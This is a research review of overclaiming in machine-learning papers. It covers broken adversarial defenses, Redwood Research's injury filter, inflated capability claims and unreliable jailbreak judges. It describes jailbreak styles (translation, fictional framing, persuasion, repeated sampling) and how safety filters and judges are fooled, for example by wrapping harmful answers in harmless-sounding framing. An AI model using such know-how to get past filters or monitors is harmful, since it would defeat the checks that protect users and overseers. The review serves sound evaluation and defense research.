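Carlini also thought that reviewers rewarded sweeping claims. As far as he could tell, a defense had to claim success under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, to get into a conference. Good papers with narrower claims were rejected, even though he believed any paper claiming strong results under all threat models was wrong. He gave no figures for rejected papers, so this part of his account is based on his impression of the field.

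These causes reinforce each other. If reviewers could reliably spot weak tests, they would reject papers that relied on them, and authors would have a reason to attack their own defenses properly.

### Difficulty or bias?

Nearly all the errors favored the defense, but that alone does not establish bias. Weak attacks make a defense look stronger than it is even when the authors have no stake in the result.

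Bias should show in other ways. Biased authors would overlook simple attacks they could have run, skip checks they knew about, and put less effort into attacking their own method than a rival's.

The best evidence comes from failures that simple attacks exposed. The 2020 re-test needed only known tools, and Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical". *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that another image defense had very little robustness, and that attack also needed no new technique.

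A simple attack can still be hard to find. The researchers who retested thirteen defenses in 2020 read each paper and its code for possible weak points, tried an attack, and revised it when it failed. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

By the rough figures in Carlini's essay, four people spent two months attacking thirteen defenses. Even if all four worked full-time, that is less than three weeks of one person's work per defense, a small fraction of the six months he supposed an author might spend building one. Most teams could have set aside three weeks, but most did not have four of the field's leading experts on attacks to do the work.

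Expertise may matter less than this suggests. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field could not stop publishing defenses "that are broken by undergrads". He added that researchers had become very good at knowing how to test correctly, "if you try hard". He doesn't say in his slides how many defenses undergraduates had broken or how much help they had.

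The evidence is mixed on why researchers skipped checks. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of the most common testing errors in early 2019, and some of the advice had been online for a year. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they were hard to apply. The paper also says that all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study appeared after the guidelines, which isn't quite right, since at least one is from 2018. But some of the missed checks were easy. One team could have found most of its defense's weakness by running its own attack for more steps.

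Carlini was most worried by the many authors who knew that a defense can appear strong because it hides the gradient, and who argued at length in their papers that theirs did not. He wrote that they were wrong in every case. They had a favorable explanation for their results and did not test it hard enough. Bias would lead to this, but an honest researcher who misunderstood the defense could do the same.

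Other checks did not exist yet. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* introduced one in 2022. The tester slightly modifies the defended classifier so that a damaging change is guaranteed to exist for every image, then runs the attack on it. If the attack finds no such change, the attack is faulty. The check caught the flawed original test for eleven of thirteen broken defenses. It missed two tests with bugs, including one in which the attack tried to move each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label. Authors who published before 2022 can't be blamed for not using this check, and its success suggests that many of them missed the failures more for lack of a good tool than out of dishonesty.

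There is almost no evidence on whether authors try less hard to break their own defenses than other people's. Carlini's remarks about time and rewards are informed testimony, but no one seems to have measured the difference. A good study would compare the hours and computing power a team spends attacking its own defenses with what it spends attacking other people's. It could also give researchers several defenses to attack without telling them which one their own group had built.

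So the record shows that better testing was possible at the time. The authors' inexperience would explain the missed failures about as well as bias would.

### How weak defenses can fill the literature

Even unbiased authors could publish mostly defenses that fail. Suppose researchers propose 100 defenses, 5 of them robust, and publish every one that passes their own test. If the test is weak, all 5 robust defenses might pass, along with 60% of the other 95, which is 57. Only 5 of the 62 published defenses, or 8%, would be robust. If a better test still passed all 5 robust defenses but only 10% of the others, an average of 14.5 defenses would be published, and 34% of them would be robust.

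In general, if a share *r* of proposals is robust and the test passes a share *p* of the weak ones, the robust share of published defenses is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) · *p*)

| Robust defenses per 100 proposed | Share of weak defenses that pass | Number published | Robust share of those published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 62 | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 14.5 | 34% |
| 20 | 60% | 68 | 29% |
| 20 | 10% | 28 | 71% |

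If 5 of every 100 defenses are robust, a test has to reject about 95% of the weak ones for half of the published defenses to be robust. This model assumes that every author runs the same test and reports the result correctly.

The model's numbers are invented, and the real ones may be more favorable. In the broad test by Croce and Hein, about a third of the papers had badly overstated results. If authors' tests let 60% of weak defenses through, the model produces that failure rate only when more than half of all proposed defenses are sound.

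The model also treats the quality of the test as fixed, but career incentives can change it over time. Smaldino and McElreath simulated this in *The natural selection of bad science*, with selection acting on laboratories. Rewards for publishing more led to worse research and more false discoveries, whatever individual researchers intended. A later study, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, explains how this can happen without anyone changing their behavior strategically. Methods get worse if less rigorous researchers publish more, and those who publish more get the jobs and pass on their methods.

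Research on defenses has not fully followed this pattern, since adaptive testing became common within three years. But the pressure that Smaldino and McElreath describe could explain why so many of the new tests were weak even though they were called adaptive.

### Targets that are hard to test

The goals that researchers chose may be partly to blame. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers working on image defenses focused on improving benchmark numbers and paid too little attention to how they obtained them. This favored quick fixes that worked by obscuring a weakness.

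They fear that work on language models will go the same way, because its usual goal combines deciding what a model should refuse with making it keep refusing under attack. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text. Some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so the models may produce it without any attack. An overall score then counts a design choice as a lack of robustness.

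Schwinn and colleagues would rather have many researchers work on narrow goals that are easy to check, such as preventing a model from using slurs. They also suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden input. Since that input is known to exist, an attack that fails to extract the key would show that the attack is weak, not that the model is robust. They acknowledge the main objection, that researchers could make progress on simple goals while real systems stay vulnerable. For example, some image defenses that resist small pixel changes fail when someone changes the colors.

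Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that independent researchers would re-test few language-model defenses, because running the models takes a lot of computing and the attacks are inefficient. That was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues released their re-test of twelve defenses later the same year. But that re-test took heavy computing and a competition with more than 500 people, so Schwinn and colleagues were right that re-testing takes substantial resources.

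*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and test. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, have broken many of the defenses in question.

Jailbreaks have no agreed definition of success. If a user supplies a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the model outputs harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness. The attacker's text also has no restriction like the pixel limit, so researchers can't prove that a defense works. They have no reliable search program either, so they can't be confident that an attack has found the worst case. Many companies also update their models without notice, so a later tester may not be testing the same system.

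Scoring also introduces errors. Since harmfulness has no formal definition, most researchers ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. That makes a defense look worse than it is.

A judge can also make a defense look stronger than it is if both detect harmful answers in a similar way. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers, and a filter and a judge both detect only the same 90. The filter blocks those 90, and the judge marks the other 10 as harmless. The paper then reports an attack success rate of zero, although 10 harmful answers got through.

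Judging errors can therefore make a defense look either stronger or weaker than it is, while a weak attack can only make it look stronger. This allows a test for bias that was not possible with the image defenses, which is to count how many judging errors in published papers favored the defense. If most did, weak attacks could not explain the imbalance. The re-tests of language-model defenses described above do not include this count.

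Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers are finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones, and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they see hardly any improvement in preventing the worst failures, as opposed to typical ones. Their subtitle therefore overstates their argument.

### Credit for another component's refusals

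Even with a strong attack, a test can mislead if it doesn't show which part of a system stopped the requests. Many systems place a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens requests, in front of a language model. Either can stop a harmful request, but papers usually report only their combined result. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how many refusals came from each. This takes no extra experiments, because when the guardrail blocks a request, the model never sees it and the user gets a fixed sentence, which researchers can count.

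They tested one guardrail that reads only text, with two open models that accept both text and images. The attacks disguised harmful requests in two ways. The table shows the results per 100 requests.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
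| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A typical results table would describe all three settings in the same way. Attackers can create the conditions in the first two rows, but the last row is a testing mistake, because a deployed guardrail never receives the request without its disguise. The mistake lowered the measured attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%.

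Zhang and colleagues put the harmful requests in images and compared two guardrails, using one of the same two models. The system with a guardrail that could read images refused all 100 requests, and the system with a text-only guardrail refused 91, so the two looked similar. But the image-reading guardrail produced 99 of its system's refusals, while the text-only guardrail produced none.

A careful researcher can make this mistake by reusing existing code. In the most widely used benchmark of jailbreaks hidden in images, each record holds the plain request next to the disguised one, with no label to tell them apart. The original code for ECSO, a defense that re-checks the model's answers when a request includes an image, has only one field for the request, so it cannot represent the difference. In one test, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points. When it received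 only what an attacker would have sent, the reduction was 3 points, which could have been chance.

A stronger attack would not have exposed the error, because the attack was the same in both cases. Not every defense benefited from the error. For example, one defense, which rewords the input several times and takes a majority vote, cut the success rate of one disguise from 57% to 2%, whichever text it was given.

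It is unclear how common the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues examined the released code of four other test programs and found no published result that the mistake had inflated. The only case they identified was their own comparison for ECSO. A guardrail's share of refusals also differs from the harm it prevents, since it may block requests that the model would have refused anyway.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

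Most of the researchers whose defenses failed did not claim to be working on catastrophic risks from AI, but those at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, were. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a filter that would practically never fail, as practice for settings where one failure could be a disaster. In their harmless stand-in for such a setting, a language model continued short stories, and the filter had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured.

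"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used human attackers to improve a filter meant to catch descriptions of injuries. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but fooled the filter, partly with a tool that suggested word changes, and the researchers trained the filter on these passages. Afterwards, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. On ordinary stories, the estimated failure rate was 0.002%, compared with 0.003% before, but the margin of error was large.

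In its first blog post, the team presented this as improved robustness and as progress towards methods that might make an AI system much less likely to only pretend to share its developers' aims. One reader objected that the training had only doubled the effort attackers needed, when he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

About four months later, the team largely agreed with him. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the paper, wrote that the tone of the original post had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). The team also added a correction to the top of the original post.

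The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury, but they fell well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and the adversarial training had not reduced their rate. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the team's own tools and wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

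The training achieved so little, according to the follow-up, because the filter was a small model and had not managed to learn from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. With the cut-off at 50%, the filter classified more than 99% of the held-out passages written with the tool as harmless, although people had labeled 79% of such passages in the training set as injurious. dmz also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' passages, which would have made it more likely to flag those passages without making it robust to others.

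The team did not retract its measurements, but its first post had overstated what they showed. The difficulty of finding failures does not explain this case well, because the team already had the tools, and 40 minutes is very little in a project that took months. The colleague did have more freedom than some attackers would, since he could write the story's continuation as well as its opening, but the original tests had allowed this too.

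A single case can't show how often safety researchers overstate their results, and this one is well known because the team corrected itself. It does show that researchers who care about catastrophic risk can still publish an overly favorable first report. The response was also unlike what Carlini expected from conferences, because the team earned some credit for publishing a disappointing result. Oliver Habryka, who had advised on the follow-up, later praised it for not "trying to always frame one's research in a positive light".

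## Do defense papers overclaim as much as capability papers?

Capability papers claim that a new method makes a model more accurate, faster or cheaper to train, and many of these gains also shrink when someone else tests the method. Finding out whether defense papers are worse would require choosing both sets of papers in the same way, then comparing how many of the published gains shrink and by how much. The selection matters a great deal, since nearly all the hand-picked defenses broke, whereas about a third of the papers in Croce and Hein's broader sample were badly wrong.

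### Machine learning for fluid equations

One of the most thorough counts for capability papers comes from physics. Engineers predict how air or water moves by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change over space and time. Ordinary software is slow to solve these equations accurately, so many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that compared the speed of such a network with a standard method on fluid-related equations. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that the network outperformed the standard method.

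McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 claims against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also gets faster when it can be less accurate. The standard method must also be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, and two more were doubtful. The 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper when they were unsure, so the true share of weak comparisons may be higher.

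A weak comparison doesn't prove that the claim is false, so McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten papers using a better standard method. The standard method beat the network in seven cases. One network that was supposedly 24 times faster was actually ten times slower. The most cited paper had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times, and its network was still faster, but only by 7 times. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the result may not hold for the other 66.

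They also looked for unreported failures. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both and none reported only negative ones.

Omitted speed comparisons are better evidence of bias. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of network, are known to be much slower than standard methods at this task. McGreivy and Hakim drew a random sample of 60 papers that used them on fluid equations. Only 5 mentioned the networks' speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned them anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 said so in the abstract. Honest measurement error can't explain why authors leave out a comparison they expect to lose, though some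 of them may have cared about something other than speed. The re-tests of defenses include no such count, so the evidence of success-seeking is stronger for these papers than for defense papers.

### Earlier re-tests of image methods

Similar problems turned up years earlier in image research. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same kind of bird. Papers over four years claimed great advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

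Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the apparent progress in metric learning to unequal comparisons. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer network than the methods it was compared with. On a standard set of bird photographs, the newer network found a correct match 48.7% of the time before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the older one. Most papers also chose their settings using results on the test pictures, which fits a method to that particular test. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned the settings on separate data, most methods performed about equally well.

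They noted that other researchers had already published similar critiques in several fields, including recommender systems and pruning. Pruning, the subject of *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), makes a network smaller by removing some of its connections.

### Reasoning in language models

Many recent papers claim to improve a language model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested several publicly available models on six sets of math problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

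They found that the usual tests were very noisy. The popular 2024 AIME mathematics set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. On small sets like this, the same model's scores varied widely when only the random seed changed. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Someone who runs each model only once can easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

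Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the smaller sets and used the best settings for each model. Nine of the models were versions of the same small DeepSeek model with extra reinforcement learning. Two were meant to give shorter answers rather than better ones. Of the other seven, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests, from 28.7% to 37.0% on the 2024 competition and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 one. Two improved modestly, but their gains carried over poorly to the newer problems. The remaining four did not improve significantly, although the paper behind three of them had reported gains of 10 to 15%.

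Reinforcement learning helped more when researchers started from a model without such earlier training. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of 500 problems from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the model's developer had also released an instruction-tuned version that scored 82.9%.

Some claims held up well. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained with reinforcement learning, beat the company's version of the same starting model on five of the six tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, also gave large gains on new problems. For example, OpenThinker scored 26.0% on the 2025 competition, compared with 7.3% for its starting model.

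A weaker kind of re-test is to compare published numbers without running anything. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers popular on social media. They argued that most had reported far too low a score for the original models. One of the papers reported that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Other researchers had measured the same model's starting score at about 64%, which would leave a gain of only about 6 points.

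A reader objected that better testing might raise the scores after training just as much. Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not check because, as far as they knew, the trained models were not public. The essay therefore shows that these papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

The most striking case involves a software bug. Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but several papers claimed that mixing the two works better. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that a common training library had been discarding data. To save memory, the library splits each batch of examples into parts and adds up their gradients before updating the model, but in one configuration only the first part's gradient reached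 the update. The bug weakened the supervised fine-tuning used for comparison but did not affect the new methods, because they ran on different software.

Fixing this bug and a smaller one raised the average score of supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0. With reinforcement learning added, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six math tests, compared with a reported 53.2 for the best of five published mixed methods. On a Llama model the gap was much larger, 43.7 to 21.5. One mixed method still had a higher average on science and general-knowledge questions. Limozin and colleagues took the scores for three of the five methods from the original papers rather than rerunning the methods.

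These re-tests do not show that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, so the training had made the model more reliable on these problems, which it could already solve. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains when earlier training had not covered a task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

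### Uneven tuning

Much of the overclaiming in capability papers comes from uneven tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that researchers usually score competing methods themselves, alongside their own. They may try many settings for their own method but copy the settings for a competing one from an earlier paper. The competing method then does worse than it could, which makes the new one look better.

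Research on LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a large model to a new task, shows how this happens. LoRA leaves the model's original table of numbers *W* unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the output is

*h* = *Wx* + *γBAx*

where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large gains over the original. But the results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the numbers. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 had used a single fixed learning rate.

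They then tuned the original and nine variants separately, and all ten reached peak performances within about 1 to 2% of each other. One variant, PiSSA, did best at a learning rate about ten times lower than the original's. In theory, the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/*λ*, where *λ* measures how sharply the model's error curves around the starting point. PiSSA starts where the error curves more sharply, so it needs smaller steps. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate therefore favors whichever one that rate suits.

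Suppose a new method scores 70 at a low learning rate and 60 at a high one, while the old method scores 62 and 70. A paper that tests only the low rate would report a gain of 8 points, even though both methods score 70 at their best settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that many variants beat the original LoRA at low learning rates, but their advantage often disappeared when the researchers tried a wider range.

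The same thing happened with optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model. Several papers claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting only AdamW's learning rate in a common recipe could make it twice as fast on a small model. After they tuned all the optimizers carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. On their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

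Defense papers have a similar problem when the author tunes the defense but not the attack. A weak attack makes a defense look good, just as an untuned older method makes a new method look good, and in both cases the author has little reason to look for the mistake. The bug that Limozin and colleagues reported had been in the library since September 2024 and had affected the comparisons in several papers.

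The error is easier to spot in a capability paper, because a reader can sometimes look up the older method's score elsewhere, as Chandak and colleagues did. When a defense has just been invented, there is no outside record of how well the best attack does against it.

### Why the sizes can't be compared directly

A broken defense often provides almost none of the protection its paper claimed, while a method with an inflated capability gain usually still performs about as well as older methods. This difference comes largely from how researchers measure results.

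Suppose a paper reports that its new training method scores 60 and an older method scores 50. Someone then tunes the older method properly and gets 58. The claimed gain falls from 10 points to 2, but anyone who uses the new method still gets a model that scores 60. Now suppose a paper reports that its defense keeps 60% accuracy under attack, and someone finds an attack that always works. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case, so it falls to zero, even if the mistake in the defense paper was no bigger than the one in the training paper.

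A fairer measure is whether a method still beats the best older one after a proper test. The table shows the results of the capability re-tests by this measure.

| Re-test | How the re-testers chose the methods | Still ahead of the older method? |
|---|---|---|
| McGreivy and Hakim | Mostly highly cited papers | 3 of 10 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, small DeepSeek models | Publicly available models | 1 of 7 clearly |
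| Limozin and colleagues, math tests | Methods with the same training data | 0 of 5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Variants of different types | None of 9 by more than 1–2% |
| Wen and colleagues | Widely used or recent optimizers | Some, by at most 1.4 times |

Several broken image defenses did just as badly by this standard, including thermometer encoding and ME-Net, which ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. The two groups look much more alike by this measure than by the size of the drop. But none of these samples was random, so they can't show which group fails more often.

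### Two ways to read the record

Safety papers may be no more careful than capability papers. Many image defenses were published at the same conferences as capability papers, so their authors faced similar reviewers and similar pressure to report success. The re-tests give little sign that defense authors tested more thoroughly, even though people can come to harm if they rely on a defense that fails.

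*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) checked 30 papers from a related field, research on finding faults in neural networks, for ten common weaknesses in experiments. The papers came from leading software-engineering venues. Every one dealt inadequately with at least three of the weaknesses, so researchers who specialize in testing can test their own methods poorly. The count doesn't show how many of the papers reached a wrong conclusion.

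Alternatively, failed defenses may just be better known than failed capability claims. Breaking defenses is an established kind of research with its own specialists, and conferences will publish a successful attack because it is a clear result. Re-testing capability claims can require a lot of computing and end with the dull finding that ten methods are about equally good. If re-testers examine a larger share of defense papers than of capability papers, they will find more failures among the defenses even if both kinds of paper overclaim equally often.

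This explanation is plausible, but re-testing capability claims is also well established. Lee and colleagues list earlier re-tests in more than a dozen areas, from text classification to recommender systems. Capability claims also face an informal test when other engineers decide whether to use a method. According to Wen and colleagues, hardly any of the new optimizers have been widely adopted for training large models, despite the claimed speedups. People learn much less about a defense from ordinary use, because the defense may seem to work until a capable attacker tries to break it.

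Overclaiming is clearly common in defense and capability papers alike, and uneven tuning is an important cause in both. The evidence gives no good reason to think defense papers are more careful, but it can't establish that they overclaim as often, or more often.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would draw defense papers and capability papers at random from the same conferences and years. Independent testers would tune attacks against each defense, and for each capability paper they would tune the older methods it is compared with. Before starting, they would choose one measure of success for both groups, such as whether a method keeps at least half of its claimed lead over the best older one. They would publish every result, including the claims that held up.

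The study would have to be large. With 100 papers in each group and a failure rate of around 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Equal effort would also be hard to define. Tuning an older method mostly takes computing power, but a good attack may require a new idea, so the study would probably miss more failures among the defenses.

Even this study would measure overclaiming, not its motive. Registered reports could help identify the motive, because a journal agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Sungmin Lee, 2026) describes a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers who choose registered reports may test riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap. If conferences randomly assigned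 defense and capability projects to one format or the other, the difference in positive results would show how much each group's success rate depends on the pressure to publish good news. Honest mistakes, such as testing a defense against a weak attack or comparing a new method with a badly tuned older one, would remain under either format.

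## Do the papers that break defenses overstate too?

Researchers who attack models also compete on a headline number, the attack success rate. A lenient definition of success inflates this rate, much as testing against a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is. The problem mainly affects jailbreak papers, most of which use an automatic judge, usually another language model, to classify answers as harmful or not.

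### Judges that count useless answers

The crudest way to judge a jailbreak is to search for refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success, even if it is nonsense. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that it was "perhaps more common than not" for jailbreak developers to exaggerate substantially. One paper had reported that translating requests into another language worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried it, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

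Researchers collected answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks and paid people to rate, from 0 to 1, how fully each of 1,361 answers gave the attacker what they asked for. A search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, and a widely used GPT-4 judge scored them 0.21 too high. The classifier that comes with HarmBench was almost exactly right on average, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low.

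Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal, and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most did much worse than their original papers had reported. A refusal scored 0, and any other answer scored the average of its ratings for being specific and convincing, with a maximum of 1. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request scored at least 0.95 on every model. Many papers had therefore exaggerated how well their own jailbreak worked, but the general warning that these models were easy to jailbreak was correct.

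Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labeled. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of answers in the first set and 93.0% in the second, ranking second to a newer judge, JADES, on both. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. That rate overstates how well it identified successes. People had counted only 73 of the 330 answers as successes, and Mu's figures imply that the judge found about 55 of these and wrongly added about 30 others. The missed successes partly offset the wrongly added ones, so its total of about 85 was only moderately too high.

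*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four judges, including HarmBench's. The team ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. The judges did only slightly better than chance on average on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

The test was hard for the judges because the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and contained only answers that a small version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. But an attack success rate counts the answers that a judge has marked as harmful, so errors among them matter most. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.

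Repeated attempts make the problem worse. One of the five attacks tries up to 10,000 times per request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful to a judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly record a success even if every answer is harmless.

Judges can also miss attacks that succeed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added harmless-sounding framing to harmful answers without changing the harmful text. This reversed the verdicts of language-model judges 57% to 100% of the time. A defended model that wraps harmful answers in cautious language would therefore look safer than it is.

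The choice of judge can change which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### The same attack at 96% and at 3%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the success rates of eight jailbreaks depend on the judge, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. One judge searched for refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives success rates averaged across the three models.

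| Jailbreak | Refusal-phrase search | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Average of all eight | 68% | 20% | 27% |
| None (plain request) | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight with two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These contained no refusal phrase, so the first judge would count them as successes.

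The ranking of the jailbreaks also changed with the number of attempts. Against one model, the fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one answer per request, while a jailbreak that rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When each could produce at most five answers, the fictional scenario succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording method 16%. The second test also gave the rewording method fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

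Nguyen and colleagues then sent the plain requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, and a request counted as a success if the answer chosen from them passed, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. So when an attack paper compares many attempts at its jailbreak with a single plain request, some of the successes it attributes to the jailbreak might have come from repeated attempts alone. Capability papers that tuned a new method but not the old one made a similarly unequal comparison.

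The study is small, and its models are far weaker than current ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs. They also did not properly check the Qwen3 judge against human labels. The gap between 96% and 3% is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but some of the smaller differences could be chance.

### Answers that get worse under attack

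A jailbroken model may do what the attacker asked but give a worse answer than it normally could. People can rarely check this for dangerous requests, because it takes expertise and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model for comparison. To avoid both problems, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked the answers.

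The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model gets 90% of questions right originally and 45% after the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

Across eight jailbreaks, the loss of accuracy, or "jailbreak tax", ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It had no clear relation to the success rate, so jailbreaks that overcame refusals equally often could differ greatly in how useful their answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A paper that reports only the success rate therefore overstates how useful some jailbreaks are to an attacker.

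This correction matters less for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the larger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The jailbreak they considered strongest against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

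Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared three Llama 3.1 models. The later study used newer models and different jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, and it counted the best of ten ways of asking each question. The loss may also be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% for some jailbreaks.

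### Do the published rates reproduce?

An attack paper could also report a lucky run, or a result that depends on details it leaves out. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having language-model agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, 22 of them with access to the original code. Each rebuilt jailbreak then ran against the same model and set of requests as in its original paper, with the same judge where feasible.

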